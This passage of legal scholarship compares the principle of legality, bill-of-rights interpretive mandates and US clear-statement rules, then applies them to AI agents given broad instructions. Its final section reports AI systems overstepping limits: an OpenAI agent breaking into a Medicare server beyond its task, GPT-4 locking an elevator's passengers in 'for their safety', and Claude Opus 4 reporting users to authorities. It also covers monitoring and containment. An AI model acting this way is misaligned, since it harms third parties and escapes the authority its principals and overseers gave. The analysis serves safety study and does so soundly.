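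The phrase "consistently with their purpose" supports this modest reading, but it cannot fully explain the difference from Britain. The majority in *Ghaidan* also refused to contradict the basic purpose of an Act, although section 3 does not mention purpose.

### The presumption and the mandates compared

| | Principle of legality | UK, section 3 | New Zealand, section 6 | Victoria, section 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
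| Where do the rights come from? | The common law | The European Convention, through the 1998 Act | The 1990 Act | The 2006 Charter |
| Must the text be ambiguous? | Not in Britain since *Simms*; Australian judges treat general words as often ambiguous | No | Not in *Fitzgerald*, though judges differ about the limits | Much as under the principle of legality |
| How far can judges stretch the words? | They can narrow general words, but express words and necessary implications prevail | They can narrow, widen or add words, but not contradict a fundamental feature | They would not reread "proved", but added an exception to a mandatory sentence | Only as far as the purpose of the provision allows |
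| Can the government justify a limit on the right? | Sometimes, as in *Leech* and *UNISON* | Yes for many rights, but not for the ban on torture | Yes under section 5, but not for the section 9 right in *Fitzgerald* | Yes under section 7(2), though judges disagree about its role in interpretation |
| What happens if the words cannot move? | The court applies the Act | The court applies the Act and may declare it incompatible | The court applies the Act and may declare it inconsistent | The court applies the Act and may declare it inconsistent |

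### What a declaration can and cannot do

A declaration of incompatibility is a formal statement by a higher court that an Act breaches a Convention right. Under section 4 of the Human Rights Act, it does not change the law or the result of the case. Ministers may amend the Act by fast-track order or ask Parliament to pass a new Act, but they do not have to do either. Anderson got a declaration, but the Home Secretary kept his power until Parliament changed the law in 2003.

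Lord Steyn thought declarations should be a last resort and that judges were using them too often. By 2004 he had counted 15, five of which higher courts had overturned, compared with ten cases in which judges had used section 3 to reinterpret a law. Ministers had told Parliament that reinterpretation would be enough in almost every case. Lord Millett was more willing to leave a breach for Parliament to correct. His approach would have respected Parliament's choice of words, but Godin-Mendoza could have lost his protected tenancy just as Parliament was preparing to extend that protection to couples like him.

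The New Zealand Bill of Rights did not originally mention declarations of inconsistency. In *Attorney-General v Taylor*, a case about a ban on prisoners voting, judges held that they had an implied power to make them. Geiringer examines the case in *The Constitutional Role of the Courts under the NZ Bill of Rights*. The British prisoners in *Moohan* could not get such a declaration under the common law.

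New Zealand courts still declare laws inconsistent with rights. In *Chisnall* (2025), the Supreme Court declared parts of two laws on the detention of high-risk offenders inconsistent with the right not to face a second penalty, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court rules on detention laws' clash with Bill of Rights*, but the declaration did not free anyone.

The Supreme Court of Victoria can make a similar declaration under the state's Charter. In *Momcilovic*, Chief Justice French thought this power valid but not judicial, because a declaration does not affect anyone's legal rights. Three of the seven judges thought the Australian Constitution did not allow it.

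The principle of legality gives courts no equivalent to a declaration that a statute is incompatible with rights, and in *Al-Kateb* Justice McHugh could only call the result tragic. A declaration can create some political pressure after Parliament has used clear words, whereas the requirement of clear words is meant to create that pressure beforehand.

### Did section 3 simply enact the principle of legality?

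In *Simms*, before the Human Rights Act was in force, Lord Hoffmann said that section 3 would enact the principle of legality as a rule of construction. Lord Rodger repeated the remark in *Ghaidan*. The two rules have much in common, because neither requires the statute to be ambiguous and both leave Parliament free to override a right. Several judges have also said that section 3 cannot defeat express words or a necessary implication.

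But the principle of legality would not have helped Godin-Mendoza, because the common law gave him no right to his partner's tenancy. He needed the court to widen a statutory benefit to include him. In *Fitzpatrick*, decided before section 3 came into force, the House of Lords held that a man in the same position did not count as his partner's spouse.

*Lambert* goes beyond the principle too. The common law has long presumed people innocent, but a statute that makes an accused person "prove" a defence expressly overrides that presumption. The British judges could change the effect of that word only because section 3 required it. Section 3 also rests on different authority from the principle. Judges applying it need not argue that the Parliament that passed the older Act meant to respect the right, because a later Parliament has instructed them to protect it.

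Lord Hoffmann's description fits Victoria's mandate, as French interpreted it, much better than Britain's. It is accurate about who has the final say in Britain but understates what judges can do before Parliament intervenes. Whether it fits New Zealand is still disputed, because O'Regan and Arnold largely accepted the comparison in *Fitzgerald* while Winkelmann rejected it.

### Proposals to repeal the Human Rights Act

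The difference between the two rules now matters in practice because two British parties want to leave the European Convention and repeal the Human Rights Act. The Conservatives adopted withdrawal as policy in October 2025, after their shadow Attorney General gave advice described in UK Human Rights Blog's *The UK can, and should, leave the Human Rights Convention* (2025). Their planned bills include one to give notice of withdrawal and another to repeal the Act, according to Newswav's *Conservatives would quit ECHR and drill in North Sea*. Reform UK has made similar proposals in its plans on illegal immigration.

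The Labour government has proposed changes to human rights law without repealing the Act. In June 2025 the then Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised domestic legislation and called for reform of the Convention (Public Law for Everyone, *Justice Secretary Shabana Mahmood on human rights reform in the UK*, 2025). Dominic Grieve, who signed the certificate in *Evans*, also wants reform within the Convention. *Patchwork Quilts and Threadbare Solutions* (Grieve and Stubberfield, 2026) argues for staying in it.

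Ekins recalls that the Conservatives promised in 2015 to scrap the Act but did not pass a replacement. In 2022 they introduced a bill to repeal it, but dropped the bill the following year. The latest plans are more detailed. The Prosperity Institute's *Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) argues that Britain helped to draft the Convention from "principles already embedded in British law". The institute has also published a draft bill that would authorise the prime minister to withdraw from the Convention and repeal the Act itself.

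### Could the common law fill the gap?

If the Convention only restated British principles, people would lose little by relying on the common law. Brant and Butler (2025), in *Reform UK's plans for getting tough on illegal immigration*, say that common law rights would still guide judges and offer "some protection". They cite *Osborn* (2013), where the Supreme Court stressed that the common law continues to develop in areas the Convention covers. Judges may already prefer the common law. The late human rights scholar Conor Gearty complained, in a column discussed on UK Human Rights Blog, that judges avoid Convention solutions and rely on the common law or other statutes instead.

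Many rights protections would survive repeal of the Human Rights Act. *Leech*, *Daly* and *UNISON* all rested on the common law, so unless the repealing Act clearly removed the protections they recognised, governments would still need clear authority to read prisoners' legal letters or charge tribunal fees that people cannot afford.

If the Human Rights Act were repealed, the common law would be a poor substitute where Parliament has already legislated in clear words, where someone needs a court to widen a benefit, as in *Ghaidan*, or where judges have not always treated the right as fundamental, as with privacy. Repeal would also end public bodies' duty under the Act to respect Convention rights, which was the basis for the proportionality review in *Ismailov*.

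A 2026 Supreme Court decision on free speech shows the difference. The Terrorism Act 2000 expressly makes it a crime to voice certain opinions supporting a banned organisation, so the principle of legality is of little help to a defendant. Under the Convention, the court could still consider whether the offence limited free expression disproportionately. It decided that the offence did not, but held that any sentence must be proportionate, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Proportionality by the back door* (2026).

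Judges could respond to repeal by recognising more common law rights. Lord Sales's second condition might make this harder, because he asks whether Parliament accepts a right, and ministers could point to repeal as evidence that Parliament does not. This evidence would be weak if the repealing Parliament had said that British law already protected the right, but judges would have to decide what the repeal meant.

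Australia has no national bill of rights, so its courts give some idea of how British judges might behave if the Human Rights Act were repealed. Chen found 33 High Court cases that discussed the principle of legality during French's eight years as Chief Justice, and argues that the judges used it to partly make up for the lack of a bill of rights. Some critics say this amounts to introducing one indirectly, without a democratic mandate. British judges who did the same after repeal would probably face that criticism from the politicians who had repealed the Act.

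## Clear-statement rules in the United States

American courts have used presumptions about unclear statutory words since at least *United States v Fisher* (1805), even though they can also strike down a statute that breaches a constitutional right. The phrase "irresistible clearness" in *Potter v Minahan* comes from *Fisher*. Americans call such a presumption a clear-statement rule: a court will not read a statute to have a certain effect unless the statute clearly states that effect. Some of these rules protect individuals much as the principle of legality does, while others protect the states or Congress, sometimes to an individual's disadvantage.

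### An artist who wanted to go to Helsinki

In the 1950s Rockwell Kent, an American artist, applied for a passport to visit England and attend a meeting of the World Council of Peace in Helsinki. The Passport Office refused, saying that he was a Communist and had long followed the party line. It also asked for a sworn statement on whether he was or had ever been a Communist, but he would not give one.

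By statute, the Secretary of State "may grant and issue passports" under rules made by the President. These general words do not mention anyone's beliefs. For most of American history, citizens could leave the country without a passport, but a 1952 Act made this unlawful during a proclaimed emergency. The emergency proclaimed during the Korean War was still in force, so refusing Kent a passport kept him in the country.

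In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Kent by five votes to four. Justice Douglas held that freedom to travel is part of the "liberty" protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that courts should "construe narrowly all delegated powers that curtail or dilute" such freedoms. Officials had mostly refused passports because they doubted an applicant's citizenship or allegiance, or suspected illegal conduct, and Douglas thought Congress had approved no other relevant grounds. Congress had passed one Act expressly restricting Communists' passports, but it had not yet taken effect. Douglas found it strange to suppose that Congress had silently granted a wider power in the meantime.

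Justice Clark, dissenting, used committee reports and debates from 1918 and 1941 to show that Congress wanted officials to stop travel that threatened national security. He also showed that the State Department had refused passports to Communists in peacetime, in the 1920s and again after the Second World War. This is good evidence of what Congress and officials wanted, but the High Court of Australia rejected similar evidence in *Saeed* because the words of the Australian Act did not go far enough.

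So far the reasoning is close to *Simms*, but the two systems differ when the legislature uses clear words. In *Aptheker v Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down the express restriction on Communists' passports, which had by then taken effect, because it limited the freedom to travel too broadly. A British court would have had to apply the restriction. Douglas had read the passport statute narrowly partly to avoid deciding whether a wider power would be constitutional, and in *Zadvydas* the Court later read an immigration detention statute narrowly partly for the same reason.

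After *Kent*, the U.S. Supreme Court still allowed some broader uses of the passport power. In *Zemel v Rusk* (1965), it held that the same statute let officials refuse to validate passports for travel to Cuba, because that policy applied to all citizens whatever their beliefs. In *Haig v Agee* (1981), it upheld the revocation of a former CIA employee's passport over his campaign to expose the agency's officers, distinguishing beliefs from conduct. It also treated the government's open assertion of the power as evidence that Congress had approved it, even though officials had rarely used it. Such evidence would not meet the test in *Coco*, which requires a decision by the legislature itself.

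### Why the FBI could break in to plant a microphone

Around midnight on 5 April 1973, FBI agents pried open a window at Larry Dalia's office in New Jersey and spent three hours hiding a microphone in the ceiling. A federal judge had approved the recording of conversations there. The order gave the room's dimensions, but neither it nor the statute, Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act 1968, mentioned breaking in. Prosecutors used the recordings to help convict Dalia over a stolen lorryload of fabric worth $250,000.

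In *Dalia v United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to approve bugging included a power to approve secret entry. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, found no sign that Congress had meant to rule out secret entry. The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Coco*, largely because its judges presumed that secret entry was not allowed unless the legislature had authorised it, and they found no sign that it had.

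Powell also gave more weight to purpose and history. Witnesses had told congressional committees that most bugging required secret entry, and he thought that "almost all" bugging would be impossible without it. That would not have been enough in *Coco*, where a power still had meaning even if police could use it only occasionally.

The Constitution also helps to explain the difference. American judges often read a statute narrowly to avoid serious doubt about whether it violates a constitutional right, as in *Kent*. Powell had no such doubt to avoid, because he first decided that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, allows secret entry under a valid warrant. Courts could also still review whether the agents had carried out the warrant reasonably. In *Coco*, the presumption against trespass came from the common law, so it applied even though the Queensland Parliament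 was free to authorise the entry.

Justice Stevens, dissenting with two others on this point, thought the presumption "should run the other way" and wanted a mandate from Congress that was "both explicit and specific". O'Grady (2014) quotes a very similar demand by the Australian judges in *Coco v R* for "unmistakable and unambiguous language". Stevens pointed out that Title III specified which crimes could justify bugging, who could apply and what a judge had to find, but contained nothing about burglary. Even opponents who warned of grave threats to privacy had never mentioned break-ins during the debates.

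Stevens had the better argument if the purpose of a clear-statement rule is to make legislators notice what they are authorising. His rule also would not have hampered the police much, because by the time of the decision the Justice Department had already told its officers to ask judges for express permission to enter.

### State judges who had to retire at 70

In *Gregory v Ashcroft* (1991), a clear-statement rule worked against the people claiming a right. Missouri's constitution required judges to retire at 70. Ellis Gregory and another state judge argued that this breached the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protected state employees but not elected officials or appointees "on the policymaking level". A governor had appointed both judges, and it was unclear whether judges make policy in the relevant sense.

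Justice O'Connor held that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear" before a court will read a federal law as overriding a state's choice of who may hold its most important offices. She did not have to decide that the exception covered judges, only that Congress had not clearly protected them. The two judges lost by seven votes to two, although two justices in the majority thought the clear-statement rule unnecessary.

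O'Connor's test sounds almost the same as the principle of legality, but she used it to protect the states. She argued that dividing power between the states and the federal government reduces the risk of tyranny, which ultimately benefits citizens. That is a reasonable argument about constitutions, but Gregory would probably have done better if the court had resolved doubts in favour of the person claiming the right.

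The same concern for the states can also protect individuals. In *Bond v United States* (2014), federal prosecutors charged a woman under a chemical weapons law after she spread irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. The Supreme Court overturned her federal conviction because Congress had not clearly indicated that the law covered local crimes.

### Power plants, student loans and tariffs

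Under the major questions doctrine, a court requires clear authority from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had statutory power to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". It had used that power to adopt a national plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the phrase was too general to authorise such a large change. Justice Kagan, dissenting, accused the majority of inventing a special rule to defeat broad powers that Congress had deliberately granted.

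In *Biden v Nebraska* (2023), the Court held, again by six votes to three, that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt. Justice Barrett agreed, and explained the doctrine with an example. A parent gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but Barrett thought most people would say the babysitter had gone beyond her instructions. Context could change the answer, for example if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter or if the babysitter were a grandparent.

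The tariff case began in 2025, when President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. The tariffs were at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

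On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act did not authorise any tariffs. All six justices in the majority relied on ordinary methods of interpretation. The Act lists several things a president may do to imports but does not mention duties. The government could not point to any other federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress had delegated its tariff power before, it had done so explicitly and usually set limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days.

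Only Chief Justice Roberts, Justice Gorsuch and Justice Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two other justices thought they did not need it. Justice Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought that the Act was clear and that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs, where courts "read the statute as written" (quoted in E&E News, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*).

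Lawfare describes this as a three-way split, and The Regulatory Review says the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". The votes give that view some support, because no majority adopted the part of the judgment that applied the doctrine. But Kavanaugh defended the doctrine for domestic cases, so it remains a serious obstacle to an agency using an old statute to make a major change in domestic policy.

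A British court could have reached the same result without considering the size of the tariffs. The rule in *Wilts United Dairies*, that ministers need Parliament's authority to raise money, would apply equally to a 1% tariff and a 145% tariff. Roberts also stressed that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, but he treated the enormous sums as a further reason for doubt.

### Gorsuch and Barrett on the babysitter

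Gorsuch and Barrett both voted against the tariffs but disagreed about why courts should require clear authority. Their dispute resembles the Australian one over whether courts use the principle of legality to predict what legislators want or to protect a value. Barrett thinks the doctrine helps a reader find the most natural meaning of a statute, because a reasonable person expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. Gorsuch thinks that it protects Congress's constitutional power to make law, and that judges should enforce it even when the ordinary meaning of the words favours the president.

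Gorsuch argues that common sense alone cannot explain the babysitter example, since children do have fun on rollercoasters. The instruction seems narrow only because the babysitter is acting for someone else, and people who act for others need clear permission to do anything extraordinary. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might have been fine.

He supports this with old English cases. In *Attwood v Munnings* (1827), the court held that an agent authorised to act for a man generally, in whatever way seemed advisable, could not accept certain debts in his name. In *Hawtayne v Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in a sudden emergency. In *Kirk v Nowill* (1786), Parliament had given a company of cutlers broad power to regulate its members, and the company seized forks it considered badly made. Lord Mansfield held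 that a power to confiscate goods had to be "expressly given".

Barrett answers that if the Constitution lets Congress delegate a power, judges should not obstruct it by refusing to read the statute naturally. She accepts that clues less obvious than an express statement can be enough to show that Congress has done so. Gorsuch gives the better account of cases such as *West Virginia*, where the statute's words could easily be read as the agency read them. Barrett's objection resembles Lord Sales's, and it is hard to answer without explaining where judges get the authority to make Congress write more clearly.

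### Which differences matter when the rule is borrowed

| Rule | What triggers it? | Can a court refuse to apply clear words? | Whom does it protect directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of legality in Britain | A threat to a fundamental right or basic legal principle | No | Usually the person affected |
| *Kent* | A threat to a constitutional liberty | Yes, as in *Aptheker* | The person affected |
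| *Gregory* | Federal interference with how a state governs itself | Yes, if Congress exceeds its constitutional powers | The states |
| Major questions doctrine | The size of the power that the executive claims | Yes, but courts very rarely strike down an Act for delegating too much | Congress |

A trigger based on the size of a government action misses small acts that seriously harm one person, such as the reading of Mark Leech's letters to his solicitor, which had no effect on the national economy. It can also catch acts that help people, such as the cancellation of student debt, which would have benefited millions of borrowers. Its advantage is that judges do not need an agreed list of rights, which British courts have struggled to produce. They do need a threshold, and Roberts did not give one, although he compared the tariffs with earlier cases involving billions of dollars.

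The strength of the presumption should also depend on how easily the legislature can correct a court's mistake. Gorsuch points out that if a court reads a statute too broadly, Congress may be unable to take the power back, because the president can veto the repeal. If a British court reads a power too narrowly, ministers can usually get a new Act through Parliament, as they did within days of *Ahmed*. In both countries, a narrow reading leaves it to the officials who want the power to seek new legislation, and they are better placed to do so than a prisoner or a passport applicant.

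The most important difference is whom the rule protects. Gorsuch describes his agency cases as "pro-principal", meaning that they protect the person who gives the authority. In *Attwood*, the strict reading protected the man who had appointed the agent against an outsider who wanted payment. The parent in Barrett's example gets the same protection against an unexpected hotel bill. But if the parent had clearly told the babysitter to take a neighbour's car without asking, taking it would be within her authority and the neighbour would still have a complaint. Parliament's clear words can override a stranger's rights because Parliament makes the law. A clear instruction from a parent or an employer can show what the agent was told to do, but it does not make the act lawful.

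## Broad instructions to AI agents and the interests of third parties

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's files. Its principal, the person it works for, often gives it a broad one-sentence instruction that doesn't specify the method. Like the power to manage prisons in *Leech*, the literal words of such an instruction can cover acts that would harm somebody its author never thought about.

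Under a rule adapted from the principle of legality, an agent would not treat a broad instruction as permission to harm the basic interests of people outside the conversation unless its principal had addressed that harm. This proposal is an inference from the courts' reasoning about statutes. Unlike the rule in Justice Barrett's babysitter example, it would protect outsiders rather than the person who gives the instruction.

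### What OpenAI's agent had been asked to do

Early on 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent "had been asked to research medical spending", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test run involving research into public spending on medicines. Both articles paraphrase the prompt, so it may have contained limits or encouragement that they leave out. Neither suggests that anyone told the agent to get past a security barrier.

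The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or deleted anything. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Australian government had not found any access to personal information either.

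OpenAI has described the fault in two ways. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says "not authorised to". The second description is more useful, because hardly anything an agent does is directed in detail. Nobody tells it which website to open first, for example, and nobody objects when it chooses. The break-in was different because it needed somebody's permission, and the instruction did not give any.

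The instruction "Research medical spending" is worded generally. It plainly covers reading published statistics, and read very literally it covers any method of getting more of them. It does not mention entering a closed part of someone else's server, and an agent can do the research without that. The test in *Coco* requires a sign that the author considered the interference and decided on it. This instruction contains no such sign, so the agent did not have permission to enter.

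The proposed rule might not have prevented the breach. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A rule about reading instructions restrains an agent only if its training makes it check its authority before it acts, and an agent trained simply to finish tasks might never check. Breaking into a computer is also generally a crime, so an agent that reliably obeyed the law would have stopped without the presumption. The presumption would be more useful where a harmful act is lawful or its legality is hard to judge.

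### What researchers take from legal interpretation

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing research on using law to guide AI systems and describes three approaches. Developers could design systems to comply with the content of the law, including rules that would bind a human in the same position. They could adapt methods of legal interpretation to help a system decide what to do when its rules are incomplete. They could also borrow legal structures to address problems of trust and cooperation.

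The first approach covers the Medicare break-in, and the second is closest to the proposal. Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons of interpretation, the traditional rules for reading legal texts, could help resolve ambiguity in the rules that developers write. They also list textualism and purposivism as alternative methods. The choice between these two matters a good deal, as the judges' split over statutory purpose in *Lee* shows. An agent that reads its instructions mainly by their purpose can easily justify an intrusion, because the intrusion usually serves that purpose.

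*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was told that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, "through inaction", to allow a human to come to harm. GPT-4 learned from an earlier passenger that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, it decided to shut the doors and lock the couple in for their own safety. It released them only after being told in a later prompt that some time had passed, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

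Nobody in this story ordered any harm. The model took its supposed authority to imprison two people from a rule meant to protect them. Judges since *Bonham* have read powers to imprison strictly, and a similar presumption applied to the model would have required more explicit authority than a duty to prevent harm. The presumption therefore has to apply to developers' protective rules as well as to users' instructions.

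He and colleagues also tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had a panel of AI interpreters judge whether responses complied with various rules, and measured disagreement using entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion is evenly divided. One remedy was to rewrite ambiguous rules, much as an agency clarifies a statute through regulations. The other was to tell the interpreters which method of interpretation to use. Both significantly reduced disagreement.

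This is good evidence that written instructions about interpretation can affect how models apply a rule, but it does not show that the resulting readings are good for third parties, since a panel can agree on a reading that harms them. A direct test of the proposal would give agents ordinary tasks that they could finish faster by harming a third party, and compare how often they did so with and without the presumption.

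### The rules developers write

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification. Kolt and colleagues argue that most training methods steer systems towards such policies or towards what individual users want. They add that companies often choose the principles opaquely and without enough public input. People outside the conversation have usually had no part in writing the policy or the user's instructions.

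Anthropic's original constitution, an ad hoc list that its researchers chose for an experiment, took account of outsiders in broad terms. It required the model not to prefer responses that encourage illegal, violent or unethical behaviour, and to choose the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". He and his colleagues point out that a model could read the second principle as a reason to harm an individual now for the sake of humanity later. They connect this risk with a later model, Claude Opus 4, which in Anthropic's tests sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it classed as "egregiously immoral". Anthropic had written no explicit rule requiring this, and they accept that it is hard to show that a vague principle caused the behaviour.

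Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their documents since then. Whatever the current wording, a general instruction to avoid harm does not settle how specific a principal must be before an agent may treat a particular harm as part of its task. The presumption is meant to answer that question.

### An agent that finds a medical file

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop gives an agent access to the shop's email and accounts and tells it to "recover all overdue invoices". One customer, a self-employed decorator, owes £1,800 and has moved house. While searching the web for her new address, the agent finds a folder of patient files that a clinic has accidentally left open to anyone. One of the files has the decorator's name on it. It probably contains her address, and might also show when she will be well enough to work.

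1. *Identify the interest.* The decorator has an interest in keeping her medical information confidential. The clinic's mistake does not remove it, just as a weakness in the Medicare server did not make the files behind it public.
2. *Identify the interference.* Noticing the file's name does little harm, but opening the file, using what it says and telling someone else about it are separate and increasingly serious acts.
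3. *Ask whether the words address it.* They do not mention medical information. "All" describes which invoices to recover, not which methods to use. There is no necessary implication either, because the shop can send reminders, telephone the customer, or start a court claim. The file would be useful, but that is not enough.
4. *Decide what to do.* The agent can usually narrow what it does and carry on. Here it leaves the file closed and looks for the address elsewhere.

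The answer changes with the act the agent is considering and with what the owner says next.

| Possible act | Has the owner addressed it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Email the decorator a reminder | Yes, this is an ordinary way to recover a debt | Go ahead |
| Open the medical file to find her address | No | Leave it closed and look elsewhere |
| Press for payment after she replies that she is in hospital | No, and the owner may prefer to wait | Ask the owner |
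| Threaten to tell her clients about her illness, on the owner's express order | Yes | Refuse |

In the third case the decorator has chosen to tell the shop about her illness, so the agent does not invade her privacy by reading her email. The agent asks the owner because the owner has to choose between prompt payment and the customer's welfare, and might not have expected that choice. In the last case the instruction is clear, but the threat would still be wrong and probably criminal.

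### Why a question may work better than a statute

Lord Hoffmann's concern in *Simms* that people overlook the full effect of general words also applies to instructions given to AI agents. Even the official inquiry behind the search policy in *Daly* overlooked legal privilege, and a shop owner who types four words has probably considered much less. If the agent asked first, the owner would have to think about the harm before approving it.

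An agent's overly narrow reading is also much easier to correct than a court's. Ministers needed an emergency Act to recover the powers they lost in *Ahmed*, whereas the shop owner can answer a question in a minute. The immigration officers in *Al-Kateb* could not ask Parliament what to do with a man whom no country would take, but an agent can often ask its principal about a case the principal did not foresee. An agent that can easily ask has less reason to guess that its principal would have approved of the harm.

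Lord Hoffmann's point about political cost applies poorly to AI agents. A minister who wants a harsh power has to ask for it in public, where opponents can object. The shop owner can approve a harm with one click, and the decorator and everyone else may never know. Asking the owner does at least establish who made the decision, if the system keeps a record of the answer.

### No judge between the agent and the outsider

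In the court cases, prison governors and ministers read their own powers broadly, and independent judges corrected them. An AI agent that interprets its own instructions is in the governor's position. Asking it to apply the principle of legality to itself is a little like asking the Home Secretary to decide *Leech*, a case about the limits of his own powers. Some scholars also stress that courts are subject to appeal and other safeguards that have no equivalent in current methods of training AI.

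The Medicare case shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. A patient whose records the agent had read would not have known to complain during that time. A court also cannot reverse the disclosure of a medical history in the way it can quash a rule.

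Controls outside the agent are therefore essential. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the security executive Aviv Nahum, who says "the thing you are trying to contain" should not also be responsible for containing itself. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so agents there work from stored copies of web pages. It says its monitoring would now detect similar activity and alert staff. Stored pages would have prevented the Medicare breach however the agent interpreted its task. But the furniture shop's agent needs email and the live web to do its job, so good judgment about its instructions matters more there.

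Governments may provide some outside review. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator in response to the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also wants "significant penalties". Penalties would give developers a reason to train agents more carefully, but a regulator could examine only a tiny fraction of the instructions that agents interpret each day.

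When a public body uses an agent, the ordinary courts can already intervene. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture Lord Sales gave in Singapore in August 2025, discusses government by automated systems (Sales, 2025). It follows from *Leech* that if an Act does not let a prison governor read every letter to a solicitor, the governor cannot acquire that power by having an agent read them. A prisoner could challenge the practice by judicial review. A private customer has no equivalent way to have a court review how a shop's agent interpreted its instructions, although she may be able to sue the shop for the harm.

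### Which interests, and how many questions?

A developer listing protected interests for agents would face harder choices than the courts have. The list has to be limited to basic interests, which excludes many harms. A payment reminder makes life worse for a debtor who is short of money, and a company that wins a contract harms its rivals, but an agent that stopped for every such harm would be useless. The list should probably leave out losses that people ordinarily have to accept from others' lawful dealings. It could begin with physical safety, liberty, private information, and control of one's home, property and accounts.

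Copying the common law's list would be a mistake, because its protection of privacy is weak and agents are much more likely to misuse data than to enter a home by force. National laws also differ. Kolt and colleagues note that a developer might choose the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer or user is, or where the affected people live. In the Medicare case, an American company's agent entered an Australian server. The law of the place where the affected people live is the best choice when the aim is to protect outsiders, but an agent may not know where they are.

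An agent can also ask too many questions. Suppose the shop has 400 overdue invoices and the agent comes across something private about one debtor in ten. If it asks every time, the owner gets 40 questions and will soon approve them without reading. If it leaves the private material alone, and asks only when ordinary methods fail and the owner has a real choice to make, it may ask only four. The agent should therefore narrow the instruction before it turns to the owner with questions.

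In automated training, an agent may have nobody to ask, since no staff could answer questions from billions of runs. It would then have to refrain from the harmful act and report that it could not finish the task. Developers would have to reward that outcome, because training that rewards only completed tasks would teach agents to avoid stopping.

### A clear instruction is not always enough

An agent's principal, unlike Parliament, has no power to override third parties' rights. If a shop owner decides to sue a debtor, the agent should help even though the claim will hurt the debtor. But the owner cannot make blackmail lawful by ordering it in plain language. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a "lower bound" for AI systems, to which developers can add other protections.

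An agent therefore has to consider both whether its principal has clearly addressed a harm and whether the principal is entitled to authorise it. The principle of legality helps only with the first question. For the second, the agent may need the consent of the person affected. The decorator could agree to let the shop see a letter from her doctor in return for more time to pay, but the shop owner could not give that consent for her, however specific the instructions to the agent.
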